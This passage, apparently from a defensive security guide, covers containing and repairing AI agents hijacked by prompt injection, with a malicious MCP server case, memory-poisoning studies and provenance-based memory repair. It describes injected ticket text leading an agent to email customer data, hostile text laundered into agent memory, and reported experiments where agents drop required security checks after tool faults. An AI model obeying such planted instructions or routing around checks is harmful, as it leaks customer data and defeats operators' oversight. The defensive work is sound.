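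A filter that withholds a ticket should leave a notice in its place, so that the employee knows to open the ticket herself. Otherwise a customer with a real complaint may never get an answer.

Human approval works only if reviewers have time to read what they approve. Suppose the invented operator's agent sends 1,500 emails a day and each takes 30 seconds to review. Reviewing them all would take twelve and a half hours a day, and the reviewers will soon be approving emails without reading them. If only 60 of the emails go to addresses new to the tenant, reviewing just those takes half an hour and would still have caught the 08:41 email. Reviewers need to see the actual recipients and text because a hijacked agent's summary of its own email can't be trusted.

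In the 08:41 attack, the agent only read from the ticket tool and did the damage with the email tool, so making the ticket tool read-only would not have stopped it. Responders can restrict either what the agent reads or what it can do afterwards. In September 2026, Gee Rittenhouse of AWS and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, published guidance with three AWS specialists. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control*, they warn that risk concentrates in an agent that has access to sensitive data, can communicate externally and reads untrusted content. Taking away any one of these removes most of the risk. The operator could keep the ticket tool running and block emails to outside addresses in any run that has read a ticket from the public form. Employees would still get their summaries and could send the replies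 themselves.

Revoking credentials also stops an attacker who has copied them, but it may not work at once. Some access tokens stay valid until they expire, and some systems check a permission once and store the result. In May 2026, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its counterparts in the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK issued guidance on AI agents that describes an attacker compromising a scheduling component connected to a support agent. Because the agent relies on stored permission decisions, it can call account-management functions that should require a fresh check. The responder should try the old credentials to confirm that the revocation worked.

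### Why telling the model to ignore a tool is not containment

A responder in a hurry may add a line to the agent's instructions telling it not to use the ticket connector. But the connector still works, and its description is still in the context. The new line is in the same context as the attacker's text, so the model may follow either. Rittenhouse and Johnson write that "the model is never the control" and that prompts can be "bypassed, ignored, or overridden".

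To disable a tool properly, the operator removes its definition from the model's input and makes the scaffolding refuse any call to it. The refusal is needed because the model may still produce a call if the tool's name appears elsewhere in the context. Removing the definition prevents a hostile description from influencing how the agent uses its other tools.

The guidance from Rittenhouse and Johnson goes further and recommends a default-deny rule: software outside the model refuses every tool call that a written policy does not explicitly allow. They call this the most critical pattern for securing agents and name Cedar and Open Policy Agent as two systems that can run it. The rule still works when an attacker has hijacked the model, but the policy has to be narrow. A policy that lets the support agent send email would have allowed the 08:41 message, while one that limits its emails to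 customers named in the current ticket would have blocked it.

### An honest tool, an altered description and a malicious tool

The same pattern of halts can come from different faults, which need different repairs. An uncompromised tool may fetch hostile content, as the ticket tool did with ticket 4471. The remedy is to remove the ticket at its source, filter for copies, and restrict what the agent can do after reading outside text. Replacing the tool or its credentials would not help, because the tool would still fetch the same ticket.

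Alternatively, somebody may have altered the tool's description. Requiring approval for calls to the tool won't help in that case, because a calendar tool's description could contain an instruction to copy customer records into emails, which the agent could follow without ever calling the calendar. The responder has to remove the altered definition, restore the last reviewed version, check every run since the change, and find out who made it. If an attacker could get into the tool maker's account, the tool's code may be unsafe too.

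A malicious tool does something its description does not mention. It may not inject any text, in which case a detector that screens text will find nothing. Filtering the tool's results is useless, and a read-only malicious tool can still copy whatever the agent sends it. The operator must remove the tool everywhere, revoke the credentials it held, and replace any password or key that passed through it. To learn what the tool did, responders should use records it could not write to, such as the mail provider's logs.

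### The postmark-mcp case

The best-known example of a malicious MCP server is postmark-mcp, which the security company Koi reported in September 2025 as the first found in real use. Postmark, an email delivery service, had published an MCP server on GitHub that lets AI assistants send email through Postmark. Somebody else copied the code and published it under the same name on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. Postmark later said that it had never published its server on npm before the incident, had no involvement with the package, and had suffered no breach of its own service.

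Koi counted fifteen versions that worked as they should before version 1.0.16 added one line that blind-copied (BCC) every email to an outside address. Koi traced the address's domain to what looked like another of the developer's projects. When the assistant used the server to send an email, the server sent it and reported success, but also sent a copy to the developer.

The Hacker News (2025) dates the first upload to 15 September and the malicious version to 17 September. Koi published its findings on 25 September, after its software flagged a change in the package's behaviour. When Koi's researchers contacted the developer, he did not reply but deleted the package from npm. This stopped new installations but left every installed copy running. Upgrading would not have helped, since ReversingLabs' *postmark-mcp* lists version 1.0.18 as malware too.

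The number of victims is unknown. Koi estimated that about 300 organisations were affected and 3,000 to 15,000 emails were stolen a day, but admits that this is guesswork. It assumed 1,500 downloads a week, with a fifth in active use. The Hacker News gives a total of 1,643 downloads, so downloads can't have continued at that rate for much more than a week, and download counts usually include automated copies made by mirrors and scanners. Koi also warns of tools that behave well for months before turning malicious. That could happen, but in this case the dates leave only two days for it. Koi sells a product that screens such packages, which may have influenced its estimates.

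Requiring a reviewer to approve each email would not have stopped this server, because it added the BCC after approval and the reviewer would have seen only the intended recipient. Blocking the operator's own traffic to the developer's domain would probably have failed too, because the operator's server contacted only Postmark, whose mail servers delivered the copies. Uninstalling the package or revoking the Postmark key it used would have worked. Koi advised users to uninstall the package, replace any credentials they had sent by email, and search their email logs for the BCC address.

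### Pinning versions and hashing definitions

Pinning a version means installing one exact release of a package and refusing newer ones until somebody has reviewed them. The operator also stores a hash of the package's files, so a file changed without a new version number fails the hash check. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend restricting agents to an approved list of tools and versions and checking these regularly.

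Many MCP servers run on another company's computers, where there is no package for the operator to pin. It can still hash the definitions that the server sends:

1. When a reviewer approves a tool, software takes its name, description and input format, and writes them in a fixed order so that harmless differences in layout do not matter.
2. It computes a hash of the result and stores it with the approved text.
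3. Whenever the server sends its list of tools, the scaffolding computes the hashes again and compares them.
4. If a hash differs or a new tool appears, the scaffolding withholds that tool and shows the reviewer the old and new text side by side.

The scaffolding should hash the exact text it is about to place in the context, because a separate program that checks the server once a night could receive a clean description while the agent receives a hostile one. MCP also lets a server announce changes to its tools mid-session, so checking only at the start is not enough.

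| Change | Does pinning the package help? | Does hashing the definition help? |
|---|---|---|
| A remote server's owner rewrites a description | No | Yes |
| A new package version adds hostile code under the old description | Yes, until somebody upgrades | No |
| A remote server's owner changes its code | No | No |
| The tool was already malicious when the operator approved it | No | No |
| An honest tool fetches a hostile ticket | No | No |

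The postmark-mcp case belongs in the second row because the change was in the code, so a hash of the definition would still have matched. Pinning would have protected a company that had already installed a clean version, but a company that first installed 1.0.16 would have pinned the malicious one. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database that software can check automatically, appeared on 26 September, nine days after the malicious release. An operator that waits two weeks before installing new releases would have read the warning first. The wait also delays security fixes, so urgent ones need a quicker route with human review.

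### Which steps can run automatically

An agent can send a customer list in under a second, while people need at least minutes to react. The September guidance therefore recommends circuit breakers, which suspend an agent without human confirmation as soon as it crosses a set limit. According to the guidance, a person may reconsider when shown a warning, but an agent won't. Containment then acts on four layers at once: it revokes credentials and suspends sessions; blocks outbound traffic; disables tools and freezes the agent's state; and restricts data while increasing logging.

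This would be a terrible response to a single halt at the invented operator, where only 7 per cent of halts are real attacks. It would suspend the agent about 200 times a day for nothing. Whether a step should run automatically depends on three quantities. Let *p* be the probability that the alert is a real attack, *L* the loss that acting now prevents compared with waiting for a person, and *C* the cost of the step if the alert is false. Acting at once pays on average when

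*p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *L*).

The halt has already blocked one copy of the attack, so *L* covers only further copies that the detector might miss. Suppose *L* is £1,000. Requiring approval for one tenant's outside emails until a responder has looked might cost £20, which is worthwhile whenever *p* is above 2 per cent, and a single halt is enough to justify it. Disabling the connector for everyone might cost £20,000, which is more than *L*, so no detector score could justify it alone. Finding 132 near-identical hostile tickets across many tenants might, partly because *L* would then be much larger. These amounts are invented, but operators can estimate their own.

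Attackers can also exploit automatic containment. If one hostile ticket disables the ticket tool for every tenant, anyone with access to a complaint form can shut down the service. An automatic step should affect only the queue, user or tenant that the text came from, unless there is separate evidence that a shared tool is at fault.

Circuit breakers work better with limits on actions than with detector scores. A rule against sending more than 20 customer records to an address new to the tenant would have stopped the 08:41 run, which caused no halt and so could not have triggered a rule based on halts. The September guidance recommends collecting at least 30 days of baseline data before tuning detection rules. Help Net Security notes that the riskiest agents keep running during that month. Crude fixed limits are the obvious way to restrict those agents until the baseline is ready.

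AWS's *Agentic security*, a blog post introducing the guidance, describes a tiered response in which software contains some behaviour immediately and people judge the rest. Advice from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners helps to decide which behaviour belongs in each tier. They advise operators to classify agents' actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, restrict permissions automatically when an agent behaves unexpectedly, and put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". They also say that designers or operators, never the agent, should decide when an action needs human approval.

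The first four steps in the containment table are easy to reverse and affect few people, so they can run automatically and stay in place until a responder reviews them. Disabling a shared tool, blocking all outbound traffic or stopping the agent should normally wait for a person on call, unless money or customer data is leaving. It is harder to decide whether revoking credentials should be automatic. It is automatic under the September guidance, but replacing a key that a dozen services share can take a day. Many systems let an administrator suspend an account instead, which stops the attacker just as well and takes seconds to undo.

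### Undoing what the agent did

Stopping an agent prevents further actions but does not undo earlier ones. The furniture company's refund list stays in the stranger's inbox, and a payment the agent has ordered will still go through.

The operator repairs such effects with compensating actions, which are new actions that offset earlier ones. If the agent issued a refund, the operator can ask the payment provider to cancel it or try to recover the money, and then add a reversing entry to the ledger. If the agent overwrote a file, the operator restores the previous version. This requires a backup that the hijacked agent could not reach, so the September guidance recommends unchangeable backups in storage that the agent's credentials cannot access. An email is the hardest case because, once it has left the mail server's queue, the responder can only ask the recipient to delete it, warn the customers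 and watch for fraud, and these steps do not make the list secret again.

El Hamraoui and colleagues define an action as irreversible if the means and information available at recovery time cannot restore the earlier state. By this definition, reversibility depends partly on what the operator saved. For example, an operator can reverse a change to a customer's delivery address if the log contains the old address, but not otherwise. Operators can therefore make more actions reversible by having the scaffolding record the old value before every change.

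Compensation can cause damage of its own, so a few precautions are worth the trouble:

- Work backwards from the last action, since later changes may depend on earlier ones.
- Check that the record still contains what the agent wrote. If the customer has since corrected her address, restoring the old one would erase her correction.
- Give each compensating action a unique identifier that the receiving system checks, so that a retry after a timeout does not take the money back twice.
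- Leave the work to a person or a fixed program. The hijacked agent's context still contains the attacker's text.

El Hamraoui and colleagues' system passes the case to a person if the agent changed anything, and they leave automatic reversal to future work. That caution seems right for now for payments and customer records, but restoring an overwritten draft is reasonable to automate.

### How agents work around a missing tool

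When a tool stops working, an agent often looks for another way to finish the task. *The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents drop security checks when they do this. The researchers gave seven language models twelve kinds of task involving file changes, uploads and database queries. Each task required a protective step first, such as backing up a file before editing it or scanning a report before uploading it. The agents ran with everything working, with random faults, or with faults aimed at the protective service. The tests included no injected text, and the researchers judged the results from the actual files, uploads and queries rather than from the agents' reports.

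Of the 756 runs, 747 ended normally. Agents acted without the required protection in 33.5 per cent of runs with no fault, 37.2 per cent with random faults and 49.4 per cent with targeted ones. Many of these agents had skipped the check from the start. Agents dropped the protection after a fault in 9 of 247 runs with random faults and 41 of 249 with targeted faults. In 39 of those 50 runs the agent still completed the task, so a user who looked only at the result would have noticed nothing wrong.

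The models differed greatly. DeepSeek Flash kept the protection in all 36 runs with targeted faults. GPT-4.1 mini never dropped the protection after a fault, but only because it often acted without it from the start, as it did in 25 of 36 runs. Five of the seven models belong to series first released in 2024 or 2025, and newer models may behave better.

A second experiment, with four models and 1,296 runs, varied how the failure was reported. Agents dropped the protection in 43 of 143 runs when the message described an explicit failure, in 44 of 143 when it described the check as incomplete, and in 48 of 142 when the status was unknown. DeepSeek V4 Pro dropped the protection more often when failures could repeat, in 20 of 36 runs when the service could fail three times compared with 7 of 36 when it could fail once. In 68 runs, agents planned unprotected actions after a verification tool correctly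 reported that the check had not succeeded. A carefully worded notice that a tool is disabled is therefore unlikely to keep an agent from working around it.

Ma and colleagues then tested ARGUS, a program that attaches security conditions to the action itself. Just before any upload, however the agent reaches it, ARGUS checks that somebody has scanned this exact version of the file and authorised this destination. They ran four models 864 times, with a third of the runs without ARGUS, a third with blocking only, and a third with blocking plus guidance on permitted alternatives. All 97 unprotected actions happened in the runs without ARGUS.

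That result is not very surprising, because a check that no action can bypass should stop every violation it covers. The effect on ordinary work is more informative. Under faults, GPT-4o mini completed 9 of 35 tasks with blocking alone and 21 of 33 with guidance. DeepSeek Flash completed 28 of 36 with blocking alone and 35 of 35 with guidance, while DeepSeek V4 Pro did almost as well without guidance as with it. A responder who restricts a tool should therefore give the agent a permitted alternative, such as saving a draft for an employee to send.

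The paper's last test covers permissions that change after a plan is approved. In 112 scripted cases, the operator's authority for an action had been revoked, had otherwise changed, or could no longer be confirmed. A version of ARGUS that checked permission again at the moment of action stopped all 112 final actions, while a version that relied on the earlier permission stopped none.

The experiments simulated broken services, not deliberately disabled tools, but the two look similar to an agent. If the invented operator disabled the ticket connector, its agent might open the same hostile ticket through a web browsing tool. Responders should look for other routes to the same data before they consider a tool contained. They should also never disable a checking tool on its own. If the operator switches off a faulty fraud check, it must also switch off refunds or make the refund system refuse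 any payment without a completed check.

### Giving the tool back

Before restoring a tool, responders should confirm that the hostile text is gone from its source and that they have repaired any memory entries it produced. They can then replay the attack as they did when tracing it, with and without the fix, and count how often the agent tries to do what the attacker wanted in each case.

Suppose the agent resists the attack in all 300 test runs. If its true failure rate were *p*, the chance of no failures in 300 independent runs would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

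*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

If none of 300 runs fails, the operator can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. With no failures, the bound is roughly three divided by the number of runs, so a bound of 0.1 per cent needs about 3,000 runs. If one of the 300 runs fails, the bound rises to about 1.6 per cent, but finding out why that run failed is more important than the new bound.

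About four hostile segments a day get past the invented operator's detector, so a failure rate of 1 per cent would allow a successful attack about every 25 days. The bound also applies only to attacks like those in the test, so 300 replays of ticket 4471 measure only the danger from that ticket. Running 30 rewordings ten times each is more useful, but these are not 300 independent tests. If all ten runs of a given wording tend to turn out the same way, the operator has in effect 30 tests, and the bound is about 9.5 per cent. The calculation does not cover attackers who adapt to the new defence.

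The fix must also not disrupt ordinary work. The responder can replay a few hundred harmless requests from before the incident and compare how many the agent completes and how many the detector halts before and after the fix. The set should include awkward requests, such as one from a customer who quotes a suspicious email and asks whether it is genuine, because a hastily written filter is most likely to block those.

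The tool then returns in stages, in keeping with the advice of the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners to expand an agent's access gradually and withdraw it again after failures. For the ticket connector, a sensible sequence would be:

1. A test tenant with invented customers.
2. Read-only access for a tenth of the connector's traffic, with new credentials.
3. Replies to customers for the same tenants, with human approval for new addresses.
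4. All tenants, with the approval rule still in place for a week or two.

Each stage needs enough traffic to reveal a problem. A tenth of the connector's traffic is 2,000 segments a day, which should produce about two halts at the normal rate and 15 if the fault that caused the 150 halts remains. Six or more halts in a day would be a good reason to go back a stage, after checking that they are not retries of one document. A rare attack could still go unnoticed at this stage, so the limits on outside emails and exported records should stay in place.

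AWS also advises retesting agents whenever the model, prompts or tools change. The operator should keep the replayed attack and the harmless requests as a permanent test and run it before approving the connector's next version.

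## Quarantining and repairing agent memory

The refund note stays in the memory of the furniture company's agent after responders restore the ticket connector, and by then other entries may repeat its contents. Responders have to hide the note from the agent, find every entry that came from it, and rebuild the useful ones without losing what the agent has properly learned about the company.

### How a stranger's text becomes company policy

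*MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark of attacks through agent memory, describes memory as a loop of writing and reading:

*M*ₜ = *U*(*M*ₜ₋₁, *τ*ₜ) and *c*ₜ = *ρ*(*M*ₜ₋₁, *x*ₜ).

*M*ₜ is the memory after session *t*, and *τ*ₜ is the record of that session, including tool results. *U* is the software's process for turning the record into memory, such as extracting facts or merging entries. Before a session starts, *ρ* selects the stored material *c*ₜ that seems relevant to the request *x*ₜ. An attacker who controls one tool result could therefore get content into *M*, and from there into later sessions, without access to the memory store.

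In some products the model saves memories by calling a tool, as the support agent did at 08:43. In others, a separate program reads the conversation and selects what to keep. Either way, the software often stores a short summary instead of the original text, and the summary may not show that the text came from an outside source.

*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) calls this loss of origin "provenance laundering". In its example, a web page suggests resuming a certain workflow when setting up monitors, and the summariser stores this as the user's own workflow. The stored version no longer contains the wording that a detector might recognise, but it keeps the instruction, which now seems to come from the user.

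The refund note came about in a similar way, when the agent reduced the stranger's paragraph to one sentence. If a nightly job then summarises the company's refund rules, that sentence may end up beside a genuine rule from a manager, with nothing to distinguish them.

Laundering can happen even when the attack does no immediate damage. In one of Xu and colleagues' tests, with a small model writing the memories, 99 per cent of the hostile texts were turned into memories that looked like user history or accepted workflow, but only 8 per cent led to the harmful action in the next task. An operator who counted only the harmful actions would badly underestimate how much of the memory needed repair.

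Within one long conversation, an agent can also lose track of where text came from, because it has to summarise earlier messages when its context fills up. *Compaction Laundering* (Dabirsiaghi, 2026) tested this step in nine open-source coding agents. Five turned the conversation into plain text before summarising it, and their summaries usually attributed planted text to the user. The attack never worked on the other four, which kept each message's sender in a separate field. A better model would not have fixed the fault, because it was in the software around the model.

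### What the attack experiments found

Early attacks on memory assumed that the attacker had a lot of access. AgentPoison, from 2024, planted specially optimised entries in an agent's memory or knowledge base. MINJA, from 2025, used only conversations with the agent, but needed several. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) objects that an outsider would rarely have access to the memory store or the user's account. That objection is fair for a personal assistant, but in a shared support agent, one user may be able to write entries that colleagues later read, so a MINJA-style attacker could be an ordinary employee of a tenant.

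In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who controls only a document that the assistant reads. They built 700 test cases by combining 15 kinds of document, such as news articles and code, with false memories that an attacker might want to plant. In 200 cases the memory was meant to change what an agent does, and in the other 500 it was meant to change how an assistant talks. Using one reusable attack template, they measured how often the system stored the false memory. They then planted memories in fresh sessions and measured how often the software retrieved them and how often the model acted on them.

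These are the results for the cases meant to change an agent's actions. The last column covers later requests on a related subject, once the software had retrieved the false memory.

| Model | Stored, when the model writes memory | Stored, when a separate program does | Acted on after retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 61.5% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 46.5% | 79% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 88.5% | 82.5% | 80% |
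| Kimi K2.6 | 81.0% | 65.0% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 59.0% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 5.5% | 60% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely stored false memories, but when one was in its context, it acted on it 60 per cent of the time. Even a model that resists injection therefore needs a clean memory, because an older model or another agent may have stored a hostile entry. With all stages combined and a separate program choosing which memories to load, attacks on agents' actions succeeded in 3 to 66 per cent of related requests, depending on the model.

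Planted memories also go unused most of the time. The software retrieved them for 94 to 98 per cent of related requests but only 13 to 18 per cent of unrelated ones. A week without trouble after a repair is weak evidence that the repair worked if nobody asked about refunds that week.

These attacks can also work on real products. Pulipaka and colleagues repeated 25 attacks by hand on the public web versions of ChatGPT and Claude. On each product, 24 of the 25 stored the false memory. They chose the 25 from attacks that had already worked, so the result doesn't measure how often a new attack would succeed. Earlier, in October 2025, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed in *When AI Remembers Too Much* that indirect injection could plant lasting instructions in the memory of Amazon Bedrock Agents, a commercial service for building agents.

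Telling the model not to store such memories helps until attackers adapt. On the cases about how an assistant talks, carefully optimised instructions reduced the storage rate for Kimi K2.6 from 95 to 6 per cent, but an attack developed against those instructions raised it to 65 per cent. *MemPoison* (2026), another benchmark, reports that defences applied when a memory is written are much less effective against attacks more complex than one false entry, such as those spread over several entries or dormant until a certain context appears. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) also concludes that defences against prompt injection cover memory poisoning incompletely. Operators should therefore expect to clean up memory at some point, even if their prevention is good.

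### Quarantining a namespace

Suppose the responder has traced an alert to the refund note. She can quarantine the furniture company's namespace in five steps:

1. Freeze writes, including those from background jobs that merge or summarise entries. Otherwise a job may copy the refund note into a new summary while she is reading it. The agent can keep working, and the scaffolding can hold new entries in a queue.
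2. Copy the whole namespace, with its old versions, timestamps, provenance and search index. The Coalition for Secure AI specifically asks responders to preserve the state of the vector database, which stores texts as lists of numbers so that software can search them by meaning.
3. Mark the suspect entries so that the retrieval code refuses to return them. As with a disabled tool, an instruction to the model is not enough.
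4. Search shared namespaces and other agents' memory for the refund account number. List every run that loaded the note, since any of them could have written its content somewhere else.
5. Remove remaining copies from search indexes, stored search results and stored answers to common questions.

Responders can easily overlook open conversations. An employee who asked about a refund before the quarantine may still have the note in her session's context. If the software writes memory at the end of each session, as it does in *MemoryDojo*, closing her window could put the note back in memory. The scaffolding should discard that context or hold any new memories from the session until somebody has reviewed them.

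Other agents may also have had more access than their operator thinks. In April 2026, Unit 42 reported a security flaw in the starter toolkit for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a platform for running agents. According to SecureW2's *AWS Bedrock ‘Agent God Mode’*, the toolkit created access roles that let any agent in an account read and poison every other agent's memory. AWS replied that nobody should use these automatically created roles in production. A responder should check the permissions that were in force during the attack, because namespace names don't show who had access.

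The Coalition's sample playbook for attacks like AgentPoison calls for isolating suspicious records, having a person review them, removing the contaminated ones, updating the search index, and resetting the agent's state if necessary. Its playbook for poisoned document collections calls for removing the item from the search index during the review and regenerating its index entry afterwards. These steps are sensible, but neither these playbooks nor the Coalition's memory-injection playbook includes a step for finding entries derived from the bad ones.

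### One entry, one namespace or all memory

The responder must also decide how much memory to hide while she investigates. Suppose the furniture company's namespace has 600 entries and the operator has 30,000 across all tenants.

| Hidden | What this stops | What can still get through | What tenants lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| The refund note | That note | Summaries and other entries based on it | Almost nothing |
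| The furniture company's 600 entries | Every entry in its namespace | Copies in shared namespaces | Everything this company has taught the agent |
| All 30,000 entries | Every stored copy | Open conversations and the original ticket | Everything any tenant has taught the agent |

Hiding the company's namespace is usually the best first step, because a responder who has just found one hostile entry doesn't yet know what else the agent derived from it. Once she knows, she can release the clean entries. Hiding all memory makes sense only if the hostile text reached a shared namespace or if agents could write to one another's memory.

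Hiding a namespace can also make the agent less safe. The namespace may contain the furniture company's rule that refunds above £200 need a manager's approval, and the agent will not know this rule while the namespace is hidden. Such a rule belongs in the refund system, where changes to memory cannot remove it. If the rule exists only in memory, the operator should require human approval for all refunds during the quarantine.

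### Repair by provenance

If every entry has a record of its parents, meaning the texts and entries that the software made it from, a program can do most of the repair. Uyar, in *Selective Revocation and Replay*, tests a method that works roughly as follows:

1. Mark the suspect texts or entries as roots.
2. Find every entry that has a root as a parent, then every entry that has one of those as a parent, and continue until a search finds nothing new.
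3. Revoke all of these entries, so that the agent can no longer retrieve them.
4. Repeat the affected writes in their original order. Leave out the hostile parents, and use the rebuilt version of any other revoked parent. If no parent is left, write nothing.
5. If some write cannot be repeated soundly, restore a checkpoint from before the attack and replay everything after it without the hostile text.

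Suppose nobody notices the refund note for a week, and the furniture company's namespace then includes these six invented entries:

| Entry | Content | Parents | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| m0 | Refunds above £200 need a manager's approval | An employee's message | Kept |
| m1 | Refunds to a certain account need no approval | Ticket 4471 | Revoked |
| m2 | Summary of the refund rules | m0 and m1 | Revoked, then rebuilt from m0 |
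| m3 | Deliveries to Scotland take two extra days | An employee's message | Kept |
| m4 | Checklist for answering refund requests | m2 | Revoked, then rebuilt from the new m2 |
| m5 | Warn Scottish customers about the delay | m3 | Kept |

The root is m1. The first search finds m2, the second finds m4, and the third finds nothing, so the program revokes m1, m2 and m4. It then writes a new summary from m0 alone and a new checklist from that summary. Rebuilding them in the opposite order would put the attacker's exemption back into the checklist. The program does not replace m1, because its only parent was hostile.

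Deleting m1 alone would have left the exemption in the summary and the checklist. Rolling the namespace back to before the attack would have removed the exemption everywhere, but the program would have had to repeat four writes instead of two. The difference grows with every harmless entry written since the attack.

How precisely the program can revoke entries depends on how detailed the provenance records are. Ticket 4471 arrived in a tool result with eleven harmless tickets. If the records show only which tool result an entry came from, the program must also revoke entries based on the harmless tickets. Replay can restore those entries, but this takes more model calls.

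Replay is unsound if the attacker influenced which writes took place and the program cannot reconstruct what would have happened otherwise. For example, the injected text might tell the agent to look up a particular customer, and the agent might then save an accurate fact about her. Removing the injected text from the saved inputs does not show which customer the agent would have looked up without it. In such cases the method falls back to a checkpoint.

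A provenance search can also miss influence that passes through people. If an employee reads the poisoned checklist and later tells the agent that some refunds need no approval, the new entry's parent is a genuine employee's message, so the search will not find it. The responder should ask the furniture company which employees relied on the agent's answers about refunds that week, and check what they have told the agent since.

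### How well revocation and replay works

Uyar argues that the repaired memory is independent of the hostile roots if four conditions hold. Every influence between sessions must pass through recorded entries, the provenance must be complete, the marked roots must include every hostile one, and repeating a write on the same inputs must give the same result. A language model will often break the last condition, so the new m2 may be worded differently from the summary the model would have written a week earlier. But it still cannot contain the attacker's exemption, because the model never sees m1 during the rebuild.

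The main test used eight chains of tasks. In each chain, an agent read a hostile file, did some harmless work, and then answered questions that showed whether the attack still worked and whether it remembered useful facts. Uyar ran the chains with two kinds of memory. Retrieval memory consists of separate entries, while summary memory is a running summary that the software keeps updating. The results for openly worded attacks were:

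| Method | Attack still works | Useful facts kept | Model calls, retrieval memory | Model calls, summary memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery | Always | 0% | 8 | 8 |
| Delete the root | Never | 0% | 8 | 8 |
| Erase all memory | Never | 0% | 8 | 8 |
| Revoke without replay | Never | 0% | 8 | 8 |
| Roll back and replay | Never | 75% | 17 | 17 |
| Revoke and replay | Never | 75% | 9 | 17 |

The later tasks took eight calls even without any recovery, so on retrieval memory, selective replay added one call and rollback added nine. Revocation without replay stopped the attack but also lost the useful facts, so most of the benefit comes from rebuilding the memory.

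On summary memory, the method fell back to rollback every time and saved nothing. This is probably because each running summary includes the previous one, so a hostile sentence affects every later version. An operator that wants efficient repairs should store separate entries and generate summaries from them when needed.

Those tests used a fixed program in place of a language model. Uyar also tried the method with a small open model, Qwen2.5 14B, on two of the chains, three times each. The attack persisted in all six runs without repair and in none of the six with it, and the repaired agents remembered the useful facts every time. In a travel-expenses case, a hostile file had led the agent to save a note to consult a restricted document. The repair revoked four entries and repeated two writes. The agent then went back to the public travel policy and still remembered a contractor's meal allowance.

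This is good evidence that the procedure can work, but the setting was very simple. The agent could only search and read local files, and the program knew from the start which file was hostile. A support team would have to identify that file first. Uyar's disguised attacks rarely lasted long enough to test the repair properly. The method also does nothing about refunds or emails the agent has already sent.

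### When nobody recorded provenance

If the record doesn't list parents, the responder can still search for the refund account number. This search finds m1, and also m2 if the summary repeats the number. If the summary says only that refunds to approved partner accounts need no approval, the search misses m2. Comparing the entries by meaning might find m2, but would probably also return m0, which is about the same subject.

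Asking a language model to infer each memory entry's origin from its text works poorly. Xu and colleagues tested a strict and a permissive version of this approach, adding 20 unrelated memories to each case. The strict version blocked every attack but also every harmless action, while the permissive one allowed 98 per cent of both. In another test, they filtered memories for signs of outside origin after a summariser had rewritten them. Attacks succeeded exactly as often as without the filter, because the summaries no longer contained those signs.

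The responder can still sort entries by time and treat everything written since the first exposure as suspect, which in the example means m1 to m5. She keeps m0, reads the rest and asks the furniture company to confirm what she can't judge. With five entries this takes minutes. If the agent has written 200 entries since the attack, restoring an older copy of the namespace may be quicker, even though the company must then teach the agent some things again.

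The restored copy has to predate the attack. If the hostile ticket first arrived on Sunday and the first halt came on Tuesday, Monday's backup is too late. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, warns that ordinary rollback can bring back a dormant instruction, and that the same agents or credentials may be able to damage the backups. A rollback also restores entries deleted since the backup, such as data that customers asked the company to erase. The operator has to repeat those deletions before letting the agent use the restored memory.

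### Limiting what a memory can authorise

An operator can reduce the damage from hostile entries that it has not found yet. Xu and colleagues propose a rule that summarising must never increase the authority of a text:

authority of a claim ≤ lowest authority among its sources.

One design ranks the sources of an agent's memories by trust, from unknown and external sources at the bottom, through trusted tools and user history, to confirmed user decisions and the system itself at the top. The software records the source when it saves an entry, in a field that the model cannot change. Before a tool call, it finds the memories that support the call by matching details such as the account or recipient. The agent may read data based on an external memory, but payments, messages and password changes require a user's recorded confirmation.

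Under this rule, the exemption in m2 still has only the authority of ticket 4471, however official the summary looks. The agent could mention the exemption to an employee but could not pay a refund on the basis of it.

In Xu and colleagues' tests, no unauthorised high-risk action got through while the records were intact. That follows largely from the design, since the hostile memories had no recorded confirmation and the software demanded one. It is more useful to know that harmless actions with a confirmation still worked, and what happened when the records were wrong:

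- With 20 per cent of the provenance missing, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 81 per cent of the harmless actions.
- With 10 per cent of confirmations forged, 9 per cent of attacks succeeded.
- With 10 per cent of actions labelled as less risky than they were, 11 per cent of attacks succeeded.

The software therefore handles missing records fairly safely, but it depends on the platform to keep those records accurate. Xu and colleagues did not fully cover memory shared between tenants, or chains of low-risk actions that together cause serious harm. An operator with many tenants would have to test both.

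### Memory controls from AWS and OWASP

In *AGENTSEC01-BP01 Implement memory isolation and integrity controls*, AWS, which sells memory as a service, first recommends partitioning an agent's memory. A template such as /support-agent/{actorId}/preferences gives each user a separate namespace, and access rules outside the model determine which namespaces an agent can reach. The service blocks requests for any other namespace. AWS accepts shared namespaces, for instance for product information, if the operator creates them deliberately and limits who can use them.

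When the service merges or updates entries, it marks outdated ones as INVALID instead of deleting them, so investigators can reconstruct what changed. AWS recommends alarms for attempts to read across namespaces and for unusually frequent writes by one agent.

For sensitive entries, AWS suggests storing an HMAC, a code computed from the text and a secret key. If somebody changes the text without the key, the code no longer matches. This would not catch the refund note, although AWS presents it as a way to catch poisoning. The agent saved the note through the normal route, so the note would receive a valid code. The partitions would have been more useful because they would have kept the note inside the furniture company's namespace.

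OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security standards and tools, offers the open-source *Agent Memory Guard*. It sits between an agent and its memory store and screens every read and write. It checks for typical injection phrases, passwords, personal data, unusually sized entries and suspiciously rapid changes. It also stores hashes of values that should never change, such as a user's identity. The operator writes a policy for whether the guard allows, redacts, quarantines or blocks a flagged entry.

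The guard also takes snapshots, which let an operator roll the memory back to an earlier state. Selective repair needs a record of each entry's parents as well. The refund note might well pass the screening, because it matches none of the guard's patterns.

### How many hostile entries screening misses

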